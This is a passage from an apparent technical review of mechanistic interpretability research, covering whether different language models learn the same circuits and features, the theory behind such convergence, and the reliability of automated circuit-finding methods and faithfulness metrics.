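To measure agreement in timing, Trott correlated each pair of models' scores across training. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because any two curves that stay flat, rise once at about the same step and then level off will correlate highly, even if the heads do different things. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

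### Induction without attention

A change of architecture can remove the very components that researchers want to match. Mamba, for example, has no attention heads and updates a hidden state at each token instead:

h_i = F_a(c_i) · h_{i−1} + F_b(c_i)

Here h_i is the state after token i. A small convolution produces c_i, a summary of token i and the three tokens before it. F_a determines how much of the old state to keep, and F_b determines what to add.

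Wang, Ge and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which was trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Pythia's features had an average correlation of 0.681 with their best matches in Mamba, compared with 0.725 for matches between two seeds of Pythia. For more than 60% of the features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the other Pythia model. Individual neurons matched much worse, with an average correlation of 0.291. Matching features also appeared in a similar order across the layers. Mamba has twice as many layers, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia would typically match one around layer 8 of Mamba.

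These averages probably overstate how similar the two models are at a deeper level. The pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and two models that receive the same tokens are almost bound to share such features. More complex features usually correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8, but this doesn't show that they had different meanings, because two features for the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples of it. Wang, Ge and colleagues did not find any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

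They then looked for the induction circuit. Take again the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage and Ada". They used path patching to find where Mamba stores the pair:

1. They changed the state just before the second "Ada", one layer at a time. The logit for the right answer fell most in layer 17 of 24.
2. They changed what each earlier token had added to that layer's state. Only one position mattered much, the token after "Lovelace", which here is "wrote".
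3. They changed what the convolution took in at "wrote". Both "Ada" and "Lovelace" turned out to matter.

Mamba combines the two names at "wrote" and stores them in its state. When "Ada" comes up again, the model retrieves "Lovelace" from that state. A transformer's induction circuit works in much the same way, but its previous-token head combines the names at "Lovelace", one position earlier. Nothing in Mamba's design requires the delay, and Wang, Ge and colleagues do not know why the model learned it. They saw signs of the same delay on the name-choosing task.

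In Trott's terms, the two circuits correspond in function and in how their steps relate, although quite different parts carry out the steps. Weak universality predicts this, and the principle is specific enough that it could have failed, for instance if a model had stored each token separately with its position. However, the evidence for the circuit comes from one small Mamba model, and Wang, Ge and colleagues describe their circuit comparison as qualitative. They repeated only the feature comparison on larger models.

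### Comparing numbers in three model families

Most large language models are transformers of similar design, so differences between families must come from details of design, data or training. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, along with Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six models answered correctly at least 98% of the time.

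They swapped the two numbers to turn a "Yes" question into a "No" question, then patched each head's output from the "Yes" run into the "No" run. A score of 1 would mean a head fully restored the original answer. They also plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation to see at which layer the "Yes" and "No" questions separated.

| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third | "Yes" and "No" separate at |
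|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 | layer 17 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 | layer 24 of 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | layer 22 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | layer 18 of 28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | layer 13 of 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | layer 18 of 42 (partly) |

In the Qwen models, the questions separated in the same layer as the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that these models share a localised circuit in which one or two heads produce the answer. In Llama and Gemma, the questions separated before the strongest head's layer, and the strongest heads seemed to amplify an existing answer. The team concluded that these two families begin producing the answer earlier and use many components to do it.

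The questions separated later in the Qwen models (61–67% of the way through) than in Llama and Gemma (41–43%). The claim that the work is spread across heads holds for Gemma, where the strongest head scores only slightly higher than the next, but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head scores more than twice as high as its second and stands out more than the strongest head in Qwen2.5-7B. Bhardia and colleagues didn't trace connections in Llama and Gemma because they saw no clear set of heads there, and they acknowledge that both models may contain circuits that their methods missed.

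The plots also may not show when the answer first appears, because they include only the two largest directions of variation and could miss a weak earlier signal. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, a head in layer 20 feeds the two important heads in layer 24, so some of the relevant computation happens before the separation becomes visible.

Even within Qwen, the connections between heads vary more across models than the heads themselves do. The strongest connection that Bhardia and colleagues measured between heads had an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. Size may also explain some of the difference between families. Llama and Gemma are the two largest models in the study, and the largest Qwen model has the weakest leading head of the four Qwen models.

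Results on computer code suggest similar timing. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For a construct such as the "for" loop, Wilam collected the neurons active on every prompt containing a loop, then removed those also active when the word "for" appeared only in a comment, a string or a name. The share that remained measures how much the model responds to the construct itself rather than the word.

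The two models largely agreed on which constructs had a high share, with rankings that correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek, whichever language the code was in. Wilam concludes that the task determines what a model represents, while where and how it does so depend on the model. The evidence covers only these two models, and Wilam leaves testing a third to later work. The method finds sets of neurons but not the connections between them, so the agreement is about features more than circuits.

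### English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, asked whether a circuit depends on the language of the prompt. They translated the name-choosing task into Chinese and gave both versions to BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They recorded how often each head contributed strongly in each language, and the two sets of frequencies correlated at 0.72. The correlation between name-choosing and an unrelated task, both in English, was 0.48. Changing the task therefore affected the model's use of its heads more than changing the language did. Most of the important heads also had the same role in both languages.

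A multilingual model might share heads only because the same weights have to handle both languages. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-2 small with CPM, a Chinese model of the same size and design trained on entirely different text. Both contained duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads in largely the same arrangement. However, CPM's top prediction was the right name only 57.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2 small.

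The circuits differed in one kind of head. GPT-2 small had negative name movers, whereas CPM had a copy-suppression head that lowers the score of the repeated name and gets its information directly from the duplicate-token heads. Both kinds of head may follow the same rule, as with GPT-2 small and Pythia.

Zhang and colleagues then chose a task on which the languages differ. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", an English speaker changes the verb to "walked", but a Chinese verb keeps the same form. In the small multilingual model Qwen2-0.5B, the heads that copy the verb worked in both languages. Another head, which favours past-tense words, was frequently active only in English. Removing the MLPs in the last few layers reduced English accuracy from 97% to 47%, while the share of Chinese prompts for which the model ranked the right verb first fell only from about 25% to 24%. The model therefore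 seems to use a shared circuit to copy the verb and additional components to produce the English ending. The small drop in Chinese is less informative because accuracy was already low.

### Words and pictures

The contrast is sharper when the same question is asked about a text and about an image. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters that accept both. In one of their five tasks, the model counts the bananas either in a list of words or in a picture. For each version, they found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80% and divided it into the components that process the list or picture, those that process the question, and those that produce the answer.

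They measured overlap as

overlap = (components in both circuits) / (components in either circuit)

and adjusted it so that random circuits would score zero. The score was close to zero for the list or picture, 12% for the question and 38% for the answer, and averaged 18%. The measure is harsher than it looks. If two circuits have 100 components each and share 55, they score 55/145, or 38%.

Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged parts between the two circuits. The text circuit still worked well on text when they replaced its question part or its answer part with the corresponding part of the image circuit, and the same was true in the other direction. Exchanging the parts that process the list or picture worked no better than using random components. So the circuits handle the question and the answer in equivalent ways, despite using mostly different components, and differ in function only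 in how they process the list or picture.

The low overlap should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. If either set of components can perform the task in one model, each search may have found only one of several adequate sets. Two circuits for the same task could then overlap poorly even without a change from text to images.

A further experiment supports the idea that the later steps are shared. In these models, the activations for an image gradually come to resemble those for the matching text, but only in late layers. Nikankin and colleagues copied the late activations back into earlier layers so that more layers could process them. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between images and text. They reported the pair of layers that worked best in each case, which may exaggerate the gain. The same change usually helped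 text less, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain on images.

### When circuits recur, and how few models have been compared

How much two models differ poorly predicts how much researchers will find in common. Copies of GPT-2 with different seeds share few neurons, yet GPT-2 small and a Chinese model share most of a circuit. The main reason is the level of comparison, since a neuron has to fire on the same tokens to count as a match, whereas a head only has to play the same role. Among these studies, only *Towards Universality* uses one measure across several degrees of difference between models, and similarity falls slowly as the difference grows, from 0.806 to 0.725 to 0.681.

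Circuits seem to recur most reliably when the text defines the steps. For example, looking one token back or noticing a repeated name means the same thing in every transformer, and in both English and Chinese. The layer and number of heads used for a step vary, since they don't affect the answer. The components that receive the input vary most when its form changes, such as from words to pictures. However, researchers chose induction and name-choosing for many of these comparisons because earlier work had already described them. Randomly selected circuits might recur much less often.

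The samples are especially small for model families. Bhardia and colleagues tested only one model from each family other than Qwen. If half of all families had a localised circuit for comparing numbers, two families picked at random would both lack one a quarter of the time. The four Qwen models are not independent evidence, since one company made them all. The comparison across languages covers one pair of languages, and the comparison for code covers two models.

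The larger comparisons also lack models trained from different seeds. Trott notes that most models come without alternative seeds or saved checkpoints, and the studies of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek used only one trained copy of each model. A second Llama, trained the same way from another seed, might compare numbers at a different depth from the first. Without such copies, researchers cannot tell how much of a difference between two families comes from the families rather than the seeds.

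## Why separately trained networks would learn the same circuit

Separately trained networks start from different random weights, so any similarity between their circuits must come from what they share, such as the task, the training data or the training procedure. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these, mostly for small and simplified networks. How much the theorems explain depends on how closely real networks match the theorems' assumptions.

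### Symmetry in the task

Many tasks have a symmetry, a change to the input that leaves the right answer the same. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after everything in it moves to the left. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues proved in *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) that in certain networks such a symmetry forces the weights to be waves.

The argument is easiest to follow for one neuron whose input is a list of d numbers arranged in a circle. The neuron has complex weights W(0), …, W(d−1), and its output depends on the sum of each weight times its input. Suppose the output never changes when the whole input moves one place around the circle. Moving the input has the same effect as moving the weights one place the other way, so the moved weights must compute the same function as the original ones. The theorem assumes that two equally large sets of weights can do this only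 if one is a constant multiple of the other, by some number c of absolute value 1. Each weight is then c times the one before. After d steps the weights are back where they started, so c^d = 1 and

W(g) = W(0) · e^(2πikg/d)

for some whole number k. The real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine that repeat k times around the circle.

With d = 4 and k = 1, the weights are 1, i, −1 and −i. The input (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 3 + i, and the same input shifted one place, (0, 3, 1, 0), gives −1 + 3i. Both have a squared absolute value of 10, so a neuron that outputs this value gives the same response to both inputs. With the weights 1, 0, 0 and 0, the neuron's outputs would be 9 and 0.

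The full theorem covers any finite group G of symmetries. If the network's output is the same for x and g·x for every g in G, and no neuron's weights are degenerate, then

W_i(g) = W_i′ ρ_i(g)†

Here W_i(g) is neuron i's weight for the element g, W_i′ is a fixed matrix, and † is the conjugate transpose. ρ_i is an irreducible representation, one that doesn't split into smaller representations. Chughtai and colleagues found the matrices of these representations in networks trained on permutations. If the weights also form a complete orthogonal set, every irreducible representation appears in the network.

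Ordinary networks don't meet these conditions. Their weights are real numbers, and Marchetti and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to real weights or to attention. The theorem also doesn't cover the Gabor filters in image networks, because a Gabor filter is a wave confined to a small patch, while the theorem's waves span the whole input.

Modular addition has a suitable symmetry, since the sum stays the same when a rises and b falls by the same amount. But the theorem requires the network's output to stay exactly the same too, and a network using the Pizza algorithm doesn't meet this condition because its logits vary with a − b. Marchetti and colleagues recovered the multiplication tables of small groups from trained weights, even with some noise in the data. However, their training objective directly rewarded invariance and orthogonal weights, so the experiment doesn't show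 that ordinary training would produce either.

### The solution with the widest margin

Symmetry alone doesn't explain why a network would avoid other solutions that are just as accurate. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, look for the reason in the size of the weights. They define a network's margin on modular addition as

margin = smallest value, over all pairs (a, b), of (logit of the right answer − highest logit of a wrong answer)

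Scaling up the weights widens the margin, so margins can only be compared fairly between networks whose weights have the same total size. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights. An earlier theorem shows that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the best possible solution approaches the widest possible for weights of that size.

The network they analyse has one hidden layer and squares its neurons' inputs:

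f(a, b)[c] = Σ_i (u_i(a) + v_i(b))² · w_i(c)

They prove that for a prime p > 2 and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the widest margin is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)). Every network that reaches it has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency k, with u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + θ_u), v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + θ_v) and w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + θ_w), where θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

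Neurons specialise in one frequency because each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in u, v and w, while the limit on size applies to the sum of the squares of all the strengths. Suppose that sum can be at most 3. If a neuron uses only one frequency, it can have a strength of 1 in each of u, v and w, and the product is 1. If it splits the limit evenly between two frequencies, each strength is about 0.71, so each product is about 0.35 and the total is only about 0.71.

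Maximising the margin rules out some solutions that fit the data perfectly. For example, a network could memorise the whole addition table with two neurons for each pair of inputs, but its margin would be narrower. It may also be too large in practice. For p = 71 it would need 10,082 neurons, while Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500.

The trained networks with squared activations closely matched the theorem. They also used the theorem's measure of size, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of the squares used in ordinary weight decay. With ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, a typical neuron had about 90% of its strength in one frequency, so the prediction nearly held outside the conditions of the proof.

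The prediction that every frequency appears fits the earlier experiments less well. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to five of 56 frequencies, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because they had attention and ReLU neurons and were trained on only 30% of the pairs. McCracken and colleagues did find every frequency in one-layer networks without a trainable embedding, which are close in design to the network in the theorem.

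Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for permutations. On S₅, the group of permutations of five items, the widest margin requires every representation except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation. Chughtai and colleagues usually found only two representations, but their main network had 128 neurons and the theorem requires at least 1,190 for S₅. A narrow network has to leave some representations out, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

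### Frequencies that compete during training

A theorem about the best solution also doesn't show that training will find it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the training process in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies, and early in training each frequency grows independently of the others. Its growth rate depends on its current strength and on how well the phases of its input and output waves align. Training also gradually aligns these phases. A frequency that starts strong and well aligned therefore outgrows the others and comes to dominate the neuron.

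Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive similar equations without assuming in advance that waves matter. They start from the table of training examples. If the first number is fixed at x, the right answer is always the second number shifted by x. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors (patterns that a shift changes only by a constant factor), and these are the waves. For a frequency r, early training then approximately follows

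du_r/dt = C · w_r · v̄_r − λ · u_r

and matching equations for v_r and w_r. The bar marks the complex conjugate, C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay.

If the three strengths are equal and aligned, and weight decay is negligible, each grows at a rate of C times its square. With C = 1, two frequencies that start at 0.10 and 0.08 reach 1.0 and 0.29 at time 9, so the larger one's lead grows from 25% to 250%. Weight decay works against this growth and suppresses neurons in which no frequency grows large soon enough. When Wang, Yao and colleagues gave 10% of the training examples random labels, a network without weight decay memorised all of them and failed on unseen pairs. A network with moderate decay generalised well and ignored the random labels.

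Both analyses cover two-layer networks with small starting weights, and their equations approximate early training. Within those limits, they show that the task makes every surviving neuron a wave, while the random starting weights determine its frequency. These random differences average out in a wide network. He and colleagues, for example, used 512 neurons for p = 23 and found all 11 frequencies. In a network that keeps only a few frequencies, the starting weights still visibly affect which ones remain.

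The data can also determine which frequency a network learns first. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports a case with p = 20 in which the numbers were encoded with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest frequency first and then the others in descending order of strength, as the paper's theory predicted.

### Why training produces induction heads

Symmetry also helps explain induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a two-layer transformer that takes a list of items and labels and must output the label of one item. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an item's vector, or 114,688 weights for D = 64. The paper proves that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions.

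The proof relies on the items, labels and positions being random vectors with no preferred direction. Rotating all the items and labels together leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so it must leave the average training update unchanged too. Only very simple weight matrices survive this requirement. For example, the first layer's attention weights always have the form

W⁽¹⁾ = [ α₁I, 0 ; 0, α₂I + α₃M ]

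The semicolon separates the matrix's two rows of blocks, I is the identity matrix, and M links each label's position to the position of the item before it. The other layers contribute twelve numbers β and four numbers γ.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. Together they form an induction head, in which α₃ lets each label attend to the item before it, β₂ finds the matching label and γ₃ outputs it. When the researchers let only these three change, the head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. Although the limit of 19 is a theorem, the finding that three are enough comes from these experiments.

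The theorem requires all weights to start at zero and every update to use the average over all possible data. It also assumes a simplified transformer, which, for example, stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream. Every item is new, so there is nothing to memorise. Ordinary text gives a model other ways to lower its loss, so the theorem does not establish that induction heads form as predictably there.

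Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models on web text to find out. They varied the batch size B (how many sequences go into each update) and the context size C (how many tokens each sequence contains). The number of training tokens before induction heads emerge was approximately

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

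With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, heads are predicted to appear after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size raises this to about 71 million tokens but requires fewer updates. The predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, which offers another explanation for why heads appeared at similar times in Pythia models of different sizes. Six of the settings also gave similar results across three seeds.

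Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues selected text to vary how many training sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens. With fewer such sequences, the heads formed more gradually and ended up weaker, and when only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair, no heads formed. They also didn't form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Similarly, in the Hapax experiment, removing repeated pairs from the training loss greatly weakened copying. Induction heads thus recur partly because nearly all large collections of text contain repeated pairs.

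### Three places for one circuit

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the theory to tasks where circuits compete. One rival of an induction head is simple memory. If "Turing" usually follows "Alan", a model can learn the pair and ignore the context. Let f_r be the share of questions about rare tokens, and f_v the share of the remaining questions where the usual answer is wrong. Once the model has memorised the common pairs, the induction circuit's training signal shrinks to a fraction

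f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

of what it would otherwise be. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, the fraction is 0.28, because memory already answers the other 72% of questions. Repetition works in the opposite direction. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the signal is about b times as strong.

Induction circuits can also compete with one another. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can form three of them. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights. One, β, helps the head in layer 2 match tokens copied by layer 1. The other, β″, helps the head in layer 3 match tokens copied by layer 2.

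| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting weights that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | large β and large β″ |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | large β |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | large β″ |

Oddly, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs a large β″, which it doesn't use. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large β″ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share a previous-token head, so they can grow together for a while. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both, and small changes in the starting weights can change whether it or one of the others wins.

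All three circuits follow the same algorithm and give the same answers. A researcher testing for induction heads would find one in each model, but ablating the head in layer 2 would remove the induction head from one model, the previous-token head from another and nothing important from the third. This is weak universality with a known source of variation, since the task determines the algorithm and the random initialization determines where in the network it forms. Trott found similar variation between seeds in the smallest Pythia models.

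The theory covers transformers without MLPs and treats some of their weights as fixed. It proves only that a model whose weights start with the simple structure will keep it. In the experiments, models that started without this structure moved towards it, but there is no proof that they must.

### The same features in rotated coordinates

Some differences between networks are only differences in coordinates. Suppose model A has two features and stores each along its own axis. Model B stores the same two features, but with the axes turned by about 53 degrees, so that A's (x, y) becomes (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y) in B:

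| Input | A's activations | B's activations | A's weights (1, 0) applied to B | Rotated weights (0.6, 0.8) applied to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Only feature 2 | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | −4 | 0 |
| Both | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | −1 | 5 |

In A, the weights (1, 0) read feature 1 and give 5, 0 and 5. The same weights give nonsense in B, but the rotated weights recover the right values. If every component of B reads and writes in the rotated coordinates, B computes exactly what A does, even though their weights look unrelated.

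A transformer's residual stream allows such rotations because, apart from a normalisation step, components only add to it and read weighted sums from it. The neurons in an MLP don't allow them, because a ReLU would turn B's (−4, 3) into (0, 3) but leave A's (0, 5) unchanged, and the rotation would no longer convert one into the other. Rotation therefore can't explain why so few neurons matched across the five copies of GPT-2.

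McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for rotations between nine seeds of Pythia-70m, and between copies of a tiny transformer trained to track nested brackets. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed usually failed on another. In most layers of Pythia, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then found the single rotation that best lined up the two models' activations on one batch of text:

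R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖

where A₁ and A₂ hold the two models' activations for the same tokens. After this rotation, the autoencoder accounted for 85–99% of the variance in the other model. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as one would expect if nothing in training favours a particular set of axes.

However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are the same. In the bracket models, the autoencoder rebuilt random noise almost as well when the noise had the same mean and correlations as real activations. A better test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so it explains part of the mismatch but leaves much of it unexplained.

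The bracket models behaved almost identically and their activations lined up well, but their weights still differed after McCann searched for the best rotation and the best ordering of heads and neurons. The models also divided the work differently among their components. The effects of ablating each component in one model correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in another, even though these models shared input and output weights.

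### One representation of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a broad explanation for recurring features. It conjectures that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. The paper argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger models are more likely to find these shared representations, and that training favours simple solutions.

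Huh and colleagues' main evidence is a score that measures whether two models place the same items close together. For example, if a vision model places a photograph of a beach near one of a harbour, a matching language model should place their captions near each other. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement. Images and captions also contain different information, which limits how far the models could converge.

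Barez and colleagues' warning about such similarity scores applies here, and Mahner and colleagues found that model-specific dimensions matter as much as shared ones. The conjecture may still be right that models are converging, since it doesn't require today's models to have converged.

Even if two models' representations converged completely, their circuits could still differ, because a representation is a set of values and a circuit is a way of computing them. For example, if each of the two XOR networks from the first section computed a feature inside a larger model, the features would match perfectly but the circuits computing them would differ.

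Comparing representations at every layer would show that the hidden neurons differ in this case, but it could still miss differences in how a layer divides a step among its attention heads.

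## Whether circuit-finding methods recover a unique mechanism

To compare how two models carry out a task, researchers must first find the circuit in each. Wang and colleagues found the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small largely by hand, but that model has about 32,500 connections between its components, and most later studies have automated the search. If a search program can return different circuits for the same model, a difference between two models' circuits may come from the search rather than the models.

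### How the search works

The program treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can receive its output through the residual stream. The researcher supplies a performance measure and pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt and a corrupted version that no longer leads to the same answer.

ACDC, a method from 2023, tests edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. It replaces each edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. Raising the threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

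Testing every edge is slow in a large model, so other methods estimate all the effects at once:

score of an edge ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the performance measure)

The gradient is the rate at which performance changes as the activation changes. A gradient measured at one point can mislead if this rate varies between the two activations, so a common version called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. The researcher then keeps the top-ranked edges, often the smallest set with at least 80% faithfulness.

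Circuit-finding methods may not recover a unique circuit when a model has redundant routes to an answer. Suppose routes A and B can each produce the answer alone. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still produces the answer. B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. In the other order, ACDC would keep A. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports such an effect in GPT-2. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, but visiting them in different orders gave different circuits for the name-choosing task. The circuits averaged 353 edges, and only 174 edges appeared in all of them. With a gradient-based method, changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit.

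### Scores that depend on the test

The faithfulness score that should settle which circuit is better depends on how the model is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated their models in the same way. They then retested the name-choosing circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Replacing ablated activations with those from another prompt, rather than with averages, lowered the score. Ablating single edges instead of whole heads raised it, in one set-up to a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

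The result even depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the right name leads by 4 logits on one prompt and by 1 on another in the full model, and by 2 on both in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

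Miller and colleagues think the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so they do not pick one correct procedure. Their example is a tiny transformer that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". Its algorithm is known because its weights came from a hand-written program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. Swapping in the edge's value from another prompt therefore changes nothing and makes the edge look useless, while setting it to zero destroys the positions and makes the edge look essential. Two studies using different ablations could therefore report different circuits for this model without either having made a mistake.

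### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what a model does. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a fifth set that sampled words roughly in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five word sets in each of five Pythia models, using fresh prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

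By the usual standards these were good circuits. In the models above 70 million parameters, each kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 left the model unable to do the task, and each did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size. The table gives their overlap (edges in both circuits divided by edges in either) and their accuracy when tested on other words:

| Pythia model | Overlap, same set of words | Overlap, different sets | Accuracy on own set | Accuracy on other sets |
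|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits for different sets of words overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same set, and the difference was statistically reliable. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four bigger models. But the circuits worked almost as well on words from the other sets. Structure alone might suggest that the models have partly separate machinery for rare and common words, an appearance that Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization".

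The averages obscure an exception in the largest model, where circuits found on the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. So a circuit found on common words can use the right mechanism and still be too small to replace one found on rarer words.

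The core of edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring all five excludes an edge whenever a substitute takes its place in one run, which is more likely when a model has more redundant routes. The core still contained much of the usual copying machinery, including all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head in the largest model.

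Makou and colleagues also added what they call band-specific edges to the strict core, and these helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. This result is harder to interpret because the gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models, yet they also report that edges found in only one condition account for almost none of that gap. The added edges may have included some that several conditions share, which would be expected to help on other bands too.

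In a final test that did not depend on ACDC, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The researchers copied the stream at the layer where this worked best, usually near the end of the model. The stream may hold little more than the answer at that point, so the result is better evidence of how the model stores the answer than of how it finds it.

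### A looser test of the same circuit

A circuit can include a head without including all of its connections. If a head feeds fifty later components and the circuit contains two of those connections, a strict test keeps only those two. A looser test, which Makou and colleagues say most studies use, keeps all fifty.

The looser test raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. In the largest model, it therefore made a badly incomplete set of edges look nearly perfect. These figures don't apply to the full circuits, which had less room to improve.

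The looser test, which keeps whole heads, can give a lower score than the test that keeps only the specified edges. Miller and colleagues found this when they retested the name-choosing circuit. The extra connections can lower the score as well as raise it, particularly when the circuit contains heads that make the right answer less likely. Scores are therefore not comparable when a circuit in one model was tested edge by edge and a circuit in another was tested head by head.

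### Networks known to use two mechanisms

To check that the tests could detect a difference in function, Makou and colleagues trained ten four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. If the prompt started with one cue, the network had to find an earlier copy of a word and give the word after it. If it started with the other, the network had to use only the final word of the prompt and answer from a fixed table of word pairs memorised in training.

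Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore established that these six networks used different components for the two rules before they searched for any circuits.

ACDC and the transfer tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and kept 99.9% of their accuracy on one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Their accuracy on the other rule was 58% in a test with two possible answers, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

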